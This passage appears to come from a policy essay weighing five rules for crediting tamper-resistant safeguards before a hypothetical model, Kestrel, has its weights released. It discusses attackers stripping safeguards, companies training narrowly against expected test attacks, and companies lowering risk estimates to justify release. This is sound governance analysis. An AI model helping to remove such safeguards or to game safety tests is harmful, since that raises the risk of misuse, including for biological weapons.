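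Durable safeguards also keep the baseline low. The alternative to Kestrel scores 58 because someone has removed its safeguard. If the safeguard had held and kept the score at 35, Kestrel would add 27 points and the company would have a much weaker argument for publishing. A safeguard that lasts therefore limits the danger from its own model and also makes the next dangerous release harder to justify. But a reviewer can never be certain that nobody has removed a safeguard privately.

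### What each rule encourages

Suppose Kestrel's safeguard cost $5 million to develop, and an early open release is worth $20 million to the company.

If the safeguard earns no credit, the company has spent $5 million and still can't publish. It would do better to spend the money on making the model less dangerous, for instance through data filtering, because any reduction in danger that survives the company's own attack still counts. A no-credit rule therefore still allows for some useful research, but it pushes companies away from work on making removal harder. That could be a serious loss if such work would eventually have produced safeguards that lasted for years.

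Governments and charities could fund that research directly and offer prizes for safeguards that survive outside attacks, without letting anyone release a dangerous model because of an early result. The damage to research is therefore a reason to fund it, but only a weak reason to credit safeguards before they merit it.

A pass mark gives companies a reason to spend up to $20 million to reach it, but no reason to spend more to exceed it. It would also make the $5 million safeguard look like a waste if the company could pass by spending $200,000 on training against the attacks it expects in the test. The $200,000 version is the kind of superficial safeguard that Casper and colleagues worry about.

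Graded credit rewards each improvement in durability, so it avoids the cliff. But the calculated risk depends on estimates of how many people will attack and how long they will persist. A company that lowered its estimate of yearly attempts from 20 to 4 would cut the calculated risk by 80 per cent without improving the safeguard. Someone with no stake in the release should make these estimates.

The comparison rule creates the worst incentives. The company can skip the $5 million safeguard and wait for a competitor to release something equally dangerous, which is cheaper if the wait costs less than $5 million. One careless competitor then makes release easier for everyone, and careful companies gain little from their caution.

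Expiring credit gives a company little reason to care about a safeguard after releasing the weights, unless the company's record affects its next release. If a company forecast that a safeguard would last six months and it lasted three weeks, a regulator could discount the company's next forecast by the same proportion. Companies would then have a reason to forecast cautiously, and over time the public would learn how accurate the forecasts are.

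### What would change the ranking

The rules give these answers for Kestrel:

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| No credit | Keep the weights; offer hosted access |
| Pass mark of $10,000 | Publish now |
| Credit by attacker, graded as in the safety case | Publish only if an equally dangerous open model is less than about seven months away |
| Expiring credit | Hold the weights for six to ten months, then publish |
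| Comparison with available models | Probably publish now |

For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, giving no credit currently looks like the best of the five rules. The others can all lead the company to publish, but each relies on something that is still very uncertain: what happens above $10,000, how soon a stripped copy appears, how long a safeguard will last, or whether four points on a test are harmless. Expiring credit comes second because the company can allow for a poor forecast by holding the weights for longer. Graded credit is third as a decision rule, although its calculation is useful under any rule because it makes the assumptions explicit. The pass mark is fourth, and comparison is last unless it has a fixed ceiling.

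Several facts could change that order:

- **Stripped copies stay private.** If hosting sites reliably removed them within hours, or attackers had strong reasons not to share, most novices would still face the original safeguard. Credit by attacker would then move to the top, and Kestrel's 94 per cent could last for years.
- **Forecasts prove accurate.** If ten safeguards in a row lasted about as long as independent testers had predicted, expiring credit would be better than no credit, because a company could plan around the date.
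- **Tests become dependable.** If safeguards that passed an outside test almost never failed later at the same budget, a pass mark would be a cheap and fair rule for moderately dangerous models.
- **The alternatives are already just as dangerous.** If several stripped models scored 62 or more and were as easy to run as Kestrel, withholding it would protect almost nobody. Comparison would then give the most sensible answer for Kestrel, though not for a successor that scored 70.

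The kind of harm matters as well. Suppose the same safeguard kept a model from writing convincing scam messages. Thousands of people might misuse the model this way, each doing limited damage, and stopping half of them for six months would prevent a lot of fraud even if a criminal gang broke the safeguard in the first week. A regulator could reasonably give substantial credit for that. With a biological weapon, one group that removes the safeguard could do more harm than everyone it stopped would have done.
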